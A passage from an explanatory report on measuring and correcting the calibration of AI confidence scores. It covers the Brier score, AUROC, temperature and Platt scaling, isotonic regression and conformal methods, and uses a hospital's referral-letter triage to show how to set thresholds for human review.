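Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>i</sub>*)².

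A right label with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one with the same score adds 0.9025. The four bands add 28.5, 32.5, 30.0 and 20.2, so the hospital's Brier score is 111.2/1,000, or 0.111, where lower is better. Giving every label a score of 0.842 would be useless, which the ECE doesn't show, but the Brier score would be worse, at 0.133.

When all outputs in a band have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

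Brier = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) (*acc<sub>b</sub>* − *conf<sub>b</sub>*)² + Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) *acc<sub>b</sub>* (1 − *acc<sub>b</sub>*).

For the hospital, the squared gaps contribute 0.002, which is the most that better calibration can remove. The remaining 0.109 comes from bands that mix right and wrong labels.

AUROC measures the ranking alone. To compute it, the hospital compares every correct output with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

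AUROC = (pairs where the correct output scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

The hospital has 842 right labels and 158 wrong ones, which makes 133,036 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label scores higher in 89,920 pairs, and 28,556 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (89,920 + 14,278)/133,036, or about 0.78. Most of the ties come from the top band, where 30 wrong labels have the same score as 570 right ones.

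Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object to reporting accuracy, ECE and AUROC side by side because none of them measures how well the score guides the decision to accept or reject an output. They instead assume a penalty for rejecting an output, calculate the penalty for the resulting decisions, and average over many possible rejection penalties. A parameter *n* controls how heavily confident errors count. For open-ended answers with *n* = 1, their formula equals one minus RLCR's training reward. They recommend *n* = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 then receives a penalty of about 4.6, compared with 2.0 when *n* = 1. Someone choosing between two suppliers could use a single figure like this, but ECE and AUROC are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a score, because poor calibration and poor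 ranking have different remedies.

### Recalibration

If a score is miscalibrated, the organisation can use checked outputs to fit a rule that replaces each score with a more accurate one. The three common rules differ mainly in flexibility. Two use the log-odds of a score, logit(*q*) = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below.

Temperature scaling divides by a single number τ. In its original form it applies to the raw values that a model converts into probabilities for its possible answers. Dividing them all by the same positive number keeps their order, so the model's chosen answer stays the same, as *SupportCal* (2026) notes. Applied to a single confidence score *q*, the rule is

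logit(*q*′) = logit(*q*)/τ.

Temperature scaling with a τ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5 but never past it, so it cannot fully correct a model that states 90% and is usually wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a one-billion-parameter model from 0.687 to 0.262 on one set of questions, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

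Platt scaling adds a constant, which lets it move scores across 0.5:

logit(*q*′) = *a* × logit(*q*) + *b*.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting rule under which a higher old score never gets a lower new score, without assuming a formula. At the hospital, the share of correct labels already falls with every step down the table, so isotonic regression gives each band its observed share as the new score.

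Fitting all three rules to the 1,000 letters, with τ, *a* and *b* chosen to make the observed results as probable as possible, gives the following:

| Rule | New scores for the four bands | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.78 |
| Temperature (τ = 1.08) | 0.94, 0.83, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.78 |
| Platt (*a* = 1.11, *b* = −0.43) | 0.95, 0.82, 0.63, 0.45 | 0.014 | 0.110 | 0.78 |
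| Isotonic | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling does not help here, because the scores in the large top band are already right and any τ that corrects the lower bands makes them wrong. Isotonic regression brings the ECE to zero, but this overstates how well the rule works, because it was fitted and tested on the same letters. The hospital should test the new scores on letters it did not use to fit them.

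Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring scores, which leaves an organisation fewer places to set a threshold. In the experiments with small models, it reduced an average of about 20 distinct scores to about five, and in the worst cases to one. Platt scaling keeps every distinct score as long as *a* is positive.

### What recalibration cannot repair

The hospital's AUROC is the same in every row of the table because none of the rules changes how the letters rank by score. After recalibration, a clerk who reads 0.60 can expect six in ten labels with that score to be right, but the score is no more useful for finding errors than it was before.

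When *Pinocchio* applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of several models, the ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034, but the AUROC stayed at 0.610. The paper's own trained scorer had a higher ECE, 0.107, but also a higher AUROC, 0.863. An organisation that sorts outputs by score should prefer the trained scorer because it ranks them better and its calibration can be corrected afterwards.

Some recalibration methods damage the ranking. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares methods on the stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had an ECE of 0.076 and an AUROC of 0.809 before recalibration. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression lowered the ECE to between 0.039 and 0.045 and hardly changed the AUROC. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average accuracy of its band, gave the lowest ECE, 0.004, but reduced the AUROC to 0.575. *Assessing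 and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) describes a related problem, in which recalibration pushed most scores close to the overall accuracy, making them correct on average but nearly identical for every output.

The share of correct answers lost to a weak ranking depends on how few errors the organisation will tolerate. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The simulation described earlier, in which a model lost 52% of its correct answers when errors were cut from 25% to 5%, used 25,000 answers. The researchers drew scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then used isotonic regression to make the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so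 that any remaining problem came from poor discrimination.

The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71. At an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same target would still mean losing about 28% of the correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, far above any the paper found in the literature on such questions.

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including the ones the model no longer answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers about 41 of every 100 questions, 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. To get an error rate of 5% among the outputs it accepts, an office would have to discard even more correct ones.

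These losses come from a simulation, and real scores with the same AUROC could do better or worse at a strict target. For example, a model might have a large group of answers that it almost never gets wrong. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the share of correct answers kept against the error rate at every threshold. Their argument covers only models that answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools. A model that labels a referral letter has the relevant facts in front of it, so the same range may not apply.

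GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also not recent models. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the stated confidence of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.851, and the trained scorer in *Pinocchio* did about as well. Both results come from other kinds of task. They are at or just above the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found, but well below 0.95.

### How current models do

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), the small test of 15 models mentioned earlier, compares stated confidence in more detail. It uses 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. There are 50 questions of each type: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, looking up a word in a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular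 day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results and adds the Brier score that each model would have received if it had stated its own overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
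| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's is due to accuracy. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. That baseline is a little unfair to them, because a guesser who is nearly always wrong and states low confidence gets a good Brier score. A fairer comparison is with giving all of a model's answers the same score. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were somewhat more informative than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were about equally informative. Those of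 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models at the time, were much worse, and nearly all of them were either close to 25% or above 80%.

The human volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. One person's results are not enough to estimate how people in general would do, and questions about the fifth word of a chapter are very different from office work.

Question difficulty has a large effect on calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier for them.

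Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers take the actual probability from US life tables. On the hardest questions, which allow a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual figure was 9.6%. On the easiest, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to confidence changing less than accuracy as questions get harder.

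The five reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE, at 0.025, and Claude Haiku 3 had the highest, at 0.267, because its stated confidence averaged 79.8% when the actual figure was 53.0%. The task is unusual because the question itself includes information about how hard it is. A model reading a referral letter has no such information about how easy the letter is to misread.

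Results for newer models vary too much by task to summarise easily. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when it judged whether portraits were AI-generated. But in a test of question answering by agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the same model put almost all its answers in the top confidence band, with a mean confidence of 98.5%, and was right 82.9% of the time.

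In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a related version, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a much harder task. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. They then removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's mean probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The AUROC was still 0.714. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems, since a list of problems with high estimates will tend to include ones the model overestimated.

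Other recent models err in the opposite direction. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. In the 37.4% of runs where it stated less than 0.7, it was right 79% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. A clerk used to one of these models' scores would misjudge the other's.

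*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a group of models specialised in making judgements and found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence and the choice of model for 15%. A supplier's calibration figures from another task are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the score will be on the hospital's letters.

### Small samples and the choice of bands

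A test on the right task can still mislead if it covers too few outputs. Suppose the hospital has relabelled its bands and the new scores are exactly right. If it then checks a fresh sample of 100 letters, with the usual 60, 20, 12 and 8 in the four bands, chance alone will produce an average ECE of about 0.05. That is twice the ECE of the uncorrected scores, so the hospital could easily conclude that recalibration had made the scores worse. With 1,000 letters, the average ECE would still be about 0.017.

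AUROC is less reliable when the sample contains few successes or few failures. Khaitan and colleagues had to decide how to count two problems that the model had solved only because the wording left out conditions. On 92 problems, the AUROC was 0.660 with these two counted as successes and 0.718 with both counted as failures. A bootstrap gives a rough estimate of such uncertainty. Software draws a new sample of the same size from the checked outputs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. It does this perhaps 2,000 times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results serves as the margin of error.

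The ECE also depends on where the bands begin and end. Suppose 100 letters have a score of 0.82 and 90 of their labels are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.88 and 80 are right. In a single band from 0.80 to 0.90, the mean score and the share right are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. If the hospital splits the band at 0.85, the ECE is 0.08.

The choice of bands affects published comparisons too. With ten bands, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a small difference in ECE between Claude Opus 4.6 (0.069) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.086). A smoothed version without bands gave 0.059 and 0.115. Khaitan and colleagues used five bands and *Pinocchio* used 15, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable. A hospital choosing between two models can avoid the problem by testing both on the same letters with the same bands and by looking at the reliability diagrams.

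### New kinds of input

A recalibration rule fitted on one kind of input may not work on another. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) shows this with models that interpret another model's internal state, tested on 20 secret words. When the checked cases were split at random, recalibration brought the ECE of almost every score close to zero, even for scores that contained hardly any information. It worked less well when the rule was fitted on ten of the words and tested on the other ten, because some words were harder than others. Similarly, testing the hospital's rule on a random split of last month's letters would make it look good, but would not show how well it will work when a new clinic starts sending referrals.

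A scorer sometimes keeps its discrimination after a change that makes its calibration much worse. The trained scorer in *Pinocchio* had an AUROC of 0.81 on four models whose answers were not in its training data, but its ECE was 0.259. Fitting a new rule on 100 checked answers lowered the ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. *Pinocchio* recommends recalibrating if the ranking still holds and training the scorer further if it does not. The text classifier from the previous section lost both its calibration and most of its discrimination on new questions, so an organisation has to measure both, and measure them again after deployment as its inputs change.

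### Calibration for subgroups

Good average calibration can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose that, of the hospital's 600 letters with a score of 0.95, 500 concern adults and 100 concern children. The model labels 490 of the adults' letters and 80 of the children's correctly. That is 570 out of 600, or 95%, so the band looks perfectly calibrated. But the model is right on 98% of the adults' letters and only 80% of the children's. The children's letters contain 20 of the band's 30 mistakes, and no clerk reads them because their scores are above the review threshold of 0.80.

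Researchers find similar differences within real tests. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested a scoring method for small models in several languages. The method's average AUROC was 0.69, but individual languages ranged from 0.58 to 0.78. In the hallucination detection experiments, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time on one type of case at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. LifeEval shows that calibration can also vary with difficulty. Overconfidence on hard questions partly cancels out underconfidence on easy ones in the average.

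The hospital can look for this by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each group it has reason to worry about, such as children, patients who need an interpreter, or letters from a particular clinic. Each diagram requires checked letters from that group. If children account for a tenth of referrals, a random sample of 500 letters will include only about 50 about children, spread over four bands, so the hospital would have to check more of them.

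It can then recalibrate the groups separately. If it relabels the top band 0.98 for adults and 0.80 for children, and the other bands as before, the overall AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.82. Recalibration normally leaves discrimination unchanged, but here it improves because the new scores take into account the patient's age, which the old ones ignored. The children's letters in the top band now rank below the adults', and a slightly higher threshold would send them to a clerk.

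## Deciding which outputs a person must review

The hospital's scores now match how often its labels are right, and it has to choose a threshold below which a clerk reviews the letter. The 0.80 used in the earlier examples was arbitrary. The hospital can set a better threshold by weighing the cost of a review against the errors the review is likely to prevent.

### Setting the threshold from costs

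Take an output with a calibrated score *s*, so that its chance of being wrong is 1 − *s*. Let *L* be the cost of an error that nobody corrects, *c* the cost of a review, and *k* the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs sent to review that the reviewer corrects. Accepting the output unread costs (1 − *s*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus (1 − *s*)(1 − *k*)*L* for the errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

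(1 − *s*) × *k* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *s* < 1 − *c*/(*kL*).

If reviewers never miss an error, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. This corresponds to the classic reject rule, which *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces back to Chow. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) derives the same threshold for legal cases.

Suppose a review costs the hospital 5 and an error costs it 100, in the same unit, and its clerks catch 70% of the wrong labels they read. The threshold is then 1 − 5/(0.7 × 100), or about 0.93. After recalibration the four bands of letters have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, so the lower three go to a clerk. A review in the 0.80 band saves 14 on average (0.2 × 0.7 × 100). A review in the top band saves only 3.5, less than the 5 it costs.

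| Letters reviewed | Errors left (70% caught) | Total cost (70% caught) | Errors left (40% caught) | Total cost (40% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 15,800 | 158 | 15,800 |
| Two lowest bands (200) | 96 | 10,640 | 123 | 13,280 |
| All below 0.93 (400) | 68 | 8,840 | 107 | 12,680 |
| All (1,000) | 47 | 9,740 | 95 | 14,480 |

Reviewing 400 letters is the cheapest policy at both catch rates, but the catch rate itself makes more difference than the exact threshold. If the clerks catch 40% of the errors instead of 70%, the cost of this policy rises by 3,840. Reviewing every letter when the catch rate is 70% adds only 900, and reviewing just the two lowest bands adds 1,800. (What raises or lowers the catch rate depends on what reviewers see and how they work, which is a subject of its own.)

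If clerks catch 70% of the errors in the letters they review, 68 errors remain. Clerks missed about 38 of these, and the other 30 are in the top band, which nobody reviews. The rule leaves out that band because reviewing its 600 letters would cost 3,000 and prevent errors worth 2,100. But 20 of the 30 errors are in letters about children, as the separate reliability diagrams showed. If the hospital gives the children's letters in that band their own score of 0.80, clerks review those 100 letters too under the rule, and the total cost falls to 7,940.

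### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that reviewers never wrongly change a correct output. If they do so for a share *f* of the correct outputs, each review also causes an expected loss of *s* × *f* × *L*. At *f* = 2%, the clerks would wrongly change about five of the 272 correct labels they read. Reviewing the 0.80 band would still be worthwhile at that rate, but not if they wrongly changed more than about 11% of the correct labels in it.

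The score also has to be calibrated, because the rule compares its actual value with a threshold. Suppose a review costs 12 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.83. The original scores put the second band at 0.85, so the hospital would skip it. But the share of right labels in that band is only 0.80, which is below the threshold, and reviewing it would save 14 per letter.

Finally, the rule as applied above uses the same cost for every error. If a "routine" label on an urgent letter costs 400 and an "urgent" label on a routine letter costs 20, the two labels need different thresholds. The threshold for "routine" is 0.98, which is higher than any score the model gives, so clerks read every letter with that label. The threshold for "urgent" is 0.64, so they read only the "urgent" letters in the two lowest score bands. Before using separate thresholds, the hospital would have to check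 that the scores are calibrated for each label.

### Risk-coverage curves

An organisation that cannot quantify the harm from an error can choose a threshold from a risk-coverage curve. The curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs against coverage, the share of outputs accepted, with one point for each possible threshold. If the hospital accepts every label, 15.8% are wrong. At 92% coverage the error rate is 12.8%, at 80% it is 8.75%, and at 60% it is 5%. The curve stops there because all 600 letters in the top band have the same score. A score that ranks outputs better gives a lower curve, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is a common summary of its performance.

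Finer confidence scores can give more choice over where to set the cutoff for human review. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained to read reports of randomised trials and answer whether an outcome went up, went down or did not change significantly. On 1,218 test questions, 7.3% of its answers were wrong. Among the 80% it was most confident in, 2.6% were wrong, and the most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors. With a group of that size, a true error rate of up to about 0.7% would be compatible with the result, even if the answers were independent.

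A ceiling on the error rate can be easy to meet when one of the possible answers is rare. Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, used a small text classifier to judge whether contract clauses show compliance with a rule. Clauses with high scores pass automatically, clauses with low scores fail automatically, and a person reviews those in between. Atri set the two thresholds to automate as many decisions as possible while keeping errors among them to at most 2%, and the system decided 96% to 98% of clauses without review. But only about 0.6% of the clauses were compliant, so a program that labeled every clause noncompliant would meet the ceiling with an error rate of about 0.6%, even though it would find none of the compliant clauses.

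### Conformal methods

An error rate read from a curve describes the sample used to draw it, and the rate may be higher on new cases. Conformal methods add a guarantee for new cases. The hospital could take 99 letters whose correct labels it knows, subtract the probability the model gave each correct label from one, and find the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.62, the hospital keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.38 (one minus 0.62) for each new letter. If the model gives a letter 0.70 for "urgent" and 0.30 for "routine", only "urgent" is kept and the letter goes through without review. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both labels are kept and the letter goes to a clerk.

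If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set contains the correct label if the value is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of at least 90%. In general, with *n* checked cases and a tolerated error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but poor scores will leave more letters with two labels.

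The 90% is the share of all letters whose label set contains the correct label, including letters that go to a clerk. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors are in letters that no clerk reads. If half the letters keep both labels and 10% of all sets miss the correct label, 20% of the unread letters are labeled wrong. Saka's results on court cases show this effect. With a target of 95%, an untuned conformal system decided 29% of the cases by itself and was right in 85.9% of those.

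An organisation that cares about errors in the outputs it accepts can control their error rate directly. It sets a maximum error rate, uses checked cases to compute an upper confidence limit on the actual rate, and accepts only as many outputs as it can while keeping that limit below the maximum. In the hospital's top band, 30 of 600 labels are wrong, which is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is nearly 7%. The hospital could defend a maximum of 7% on this evidence, but not 5%.

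Both kinds of guarantee depend on new cases resembling the checked ones, so neither holds if the inputs change. An average guarantee, like good average calibration, can also hold while one group, such as the children's letters, has many errors.

### Combining measures of uncertainty

Saka, who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, tested in August 2026 whether a more elaborate treatment of uncertainty helps. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which had found a violation in half of them. The models gave a probability of a violation for each case and a separate rating for each paragraph of the facts. A pipeline then combined the paragraph ratings in several ways, such as updating the odds of a violation paragraph by paragraph or discounting paragraphs that overlapped.

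The pipeline did not improve the predictions. Compared with having the models judge the whole case, it lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.82 for Opus and from 0.85 to 0.78 for GPT-5.5. A baseline that used only word frequencies reached 0.83. The pipeline also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 and 0.21 to about 0.46. It started from the 89.8% violation rate in the training data, but only half of the test cases were violations.

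Saka concludes that the value of such a pipeline is in sorting cases for review. After Saka removed one harmful method, the pipeline sent about 87% of the errors to review, compared with 68% when using the models' own probabilities. But it also sent 79% of all cases to review, compared with 41% to 49% using those probabilities, and a random 79% of cases would contain about 79% of the errors. Calculated from the published shares, the pipeline was wrong on about 21% of the cases it decided, compared with about 13% for the models alone. This part of the test therefore only weakly supports Saka's conclusion.

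A tuned version, with a separate threshold for each outcome and an upper limit on the error rate, gives better support. Saka tested it on 1,000 cases, using scores based on word frequencies because the language models had rated only 200 of the cases. The system decided 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of those right, which means about five wrong decisions. Calling 140 randomly chosen cases violations would have produced about 14. The sorting clearly helped, but a lawyer would still have to read the other 86% of the cases.

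The guarantee also failed for the rare cases without a violation, where it was most needed. Their error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 46% of the random splits of the data, although the method should allow this in only 5%. There were too few of these cases to set their threshold reliably. No lawyers took part in the study, and it counted an error as caught whenever the system sent the case to review, which assumes a perfect reviewer.

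### Learning to defer

A low score shows that the model is unsure, but the reviewer may be unsure about the same case. Learning to defer means choosing the cases in which the person is likely to do better. If *m* is the chance that the model is right on a case and *h* is the chance that the answer is right after a person has dealt with it, sending the case to the person pays when

(*h* − *m*) × *L* > *c*.

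If the model's label is right with probability *s*, and a clerk leaves correct labels alone and fixes a share *k* of the wrong ones, the label after review is right with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*k*. Review therefore adds (1 − *s*)*k*. The hospital's rule is a special case that uses the same *k* for every letter, but in practice *k* varies. A clerk may read a badly scanned letter no better than the model does, while a dermatologist may improve on a model that is 93% sure about a skin lesion. To estimate how *k* varies, the hospital needs past cases with the model's label, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer.

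Li's experiment shows what can happen when the fallback is weaker than the original model. The fallback was Gemma 4 31B-it, a larger language model with no training for the task. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.7% for Li's own model. Sending Gemma the 10% of questions on which Li's model was least confident gave a combined accuracy of 93.4%, which Li does not claim as a real gain. Accuracy fell to 91.7% when 20% were sent and to 87.7% when 50% were sent. Gemma was right on only 37 of the questions that the smaller model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the smaller model got right. A rule trained to pick the best questions to hand over did no better than the plain confidence score.

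The same approach can work with a stronger fallback. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 955 lung nodules as benign or malignant from written descriptions of standard radiological features. The system kept the language model's answer when the recalibrated probability of malignancy was at least 0.78 or at most 0.22, which covered 76.5% of the nodules. The rest went to a specialist model trained on the scans. The combination was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the specialist alone.

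Without recalibration, the language model would have kept only 65.5% of cases at the same threshold, and the overall results would have been slightly worse. The test was easier than clinical practice would be, because the researchers left out nodules that radiologists had rated as indeterminate, which are the ones a hospital would most want the system to defer to a person. The correct answers came from radiologists' ratings that biopsies had not confirmed, and no radiologist reviewed the deferred cases.

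### Judging the model and the reviewer together

When the fallback is a person, an organisation has to measure or assume how well that person will do. READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues developed at the company Scale AI, makes this part of the calculation. If *C* is the coverage, *A* the accuracy of the accepted outputs and *H* the share of reviewed outputs that end up right, the accuracy of the whole process is

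*R* = *C* × *A* + (1 − *C*) × *H*.

*H* is the share of reviewed letters that end up with the right label, which is different from the catch rate. Of the 400 letters that the hospital's clerks read, 272 already have the right label. The clerks catch 70% of the other 128 errors, so *H* is 90.4%. The accuracy of the whole process is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.904, or 93.2%, which matches the 68 errors in the table.

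Chatrath and colleagues applied the formula to 16 AI agents and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in the answer. They chose a threshold for each agent on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. To pass, the agent and its reviewers had to be at least 76% accurate, even at the lower end of the margin of error.

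Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to review, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC were practically unrelated.

Comparing agents by how much review they need to reach a single accuracy target is rough, because some agents use only a few different confidence scores, which limits the thresholds available. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it had to send 61.9% of its cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold gave much higher accuracy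 than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

No clinician reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, so no threshold could bring the whole process above 90%. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. The researchers also calculated what share of each agent's reviewed cases had to end up right for the chosen threshold to pass. This was at least 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare this minimum with its own reviewers' accuracy in a trial before relying on the system.

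Thresholds that meet a target on old cases often miss it on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to exceed the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds set with this margin met the target on the second half, compared with 46% of those set without it.

The researchers could try many thresholds on the same saved runs because the review took place after the agent had finished. If a clinician can correct an agent midway, the correction changes what the agent does next, so each review policy needs its own runs or a simulation.

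### When the number of reviews is fixed

The cost rule assumes that the hospital can pay for every worthwhile review. If its clerks have time for only 200 letters a week, they should start with the letters where a review saves the most for its cost, ranking them by (1 − *s*) × *k* × *L*/*c*. If the catch rate and the costs are the same for every letter, they should review the 200 lowest-scoring letters. Reviewing the 200 letters in the 0.80 band as well would cost 1,000 and save 2,800, which is a good reason to hire more help.

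The review order can change if clerks are less likely to catch some errors than others. Suppose most of the letters with a score of 0.50 are illegible scans, and clerks catch only 20% of the wrong labels among them. Reviewing one of these letters saves 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 on average. A letter with a score of 0.80 and the usual catch rate of 70% should come first, because reviewing it saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14.

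Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained an error that the researchers had introduced. One queue ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that risk by estimates of how easily someone could repair the error and how serious it was. (The cost of a review was the same for every answer.)

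When there was time to review 144 answers, almost all of those selected for either queue were wrong. Using the evidence, a reviewer could fix about 43 of the errors in the first queue and about 102 in the second. Reviewing the first queue would therefore leave 88.1% of all the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% for the second.

The second queue left more harm unreviewed when the researchers weighted errors by severity. It never included answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because these were hard to repair. No person reviewed any answers in the study, and a fixed rule decided which errors counted as repairable. A real reviewer who cannot correct an answer can still withhold it or ask a colleague, but the main measure does not count the value of those actions. A hospital that used this ranking would need to add that value, or its most serious doubtful cases could stay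 at the bottom of the queue.

Reviews also take time. The usual models of learning to defer assign each review a fixed penalty and assume that its result is available at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a queue, so a post sent to a human moderator may wait behind others. If a hospital sends 400 letters a week to clerks who can read 300, the backlog grows by 100 letters every week. An urgent letter in that backlog may suffer the delay that review was meant to prevent. Unless the hospital can find more reviewers, it should lower the confidence threshold for review as the queue grows, so that fewer letters go to the clerks.

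Lykouris and Weng also point out that moderators label only the posts that the algorithm selects for them. If the hospital updated its scores using only reviewed letters, it would again learn nothing about the top band.

Some low scores are better handled by finding missing information or rewriting the rules than by adding another reviewer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a content-moderation study by the advertising-technology company Zefr and the Technion in Israel, distinguishes two reasons for doubt. According to a summary by ZDNet Korea, a post with missing context goes to an experienced moderator, while a post that the rules do not clearly cover is a sign that the rules need rewriting. At the hospital, a clerk could phone the family doctor about an incomplete letter. If the referral guidelines do not specify whether a certain symptom is urgent, different clerks will mostly give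 inconsistent answers.

### Reviewing everything when errors are severe

Some people argue that in certain areas a person should check every output, whatever its score. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) cites policy experts who consider fully automated content moderation socially undesirable, no matter how accurate the algorithm is. On this view, a decision about someone's speech, health or income needs a person who can be held accountable for it. The law may also require human involvement.

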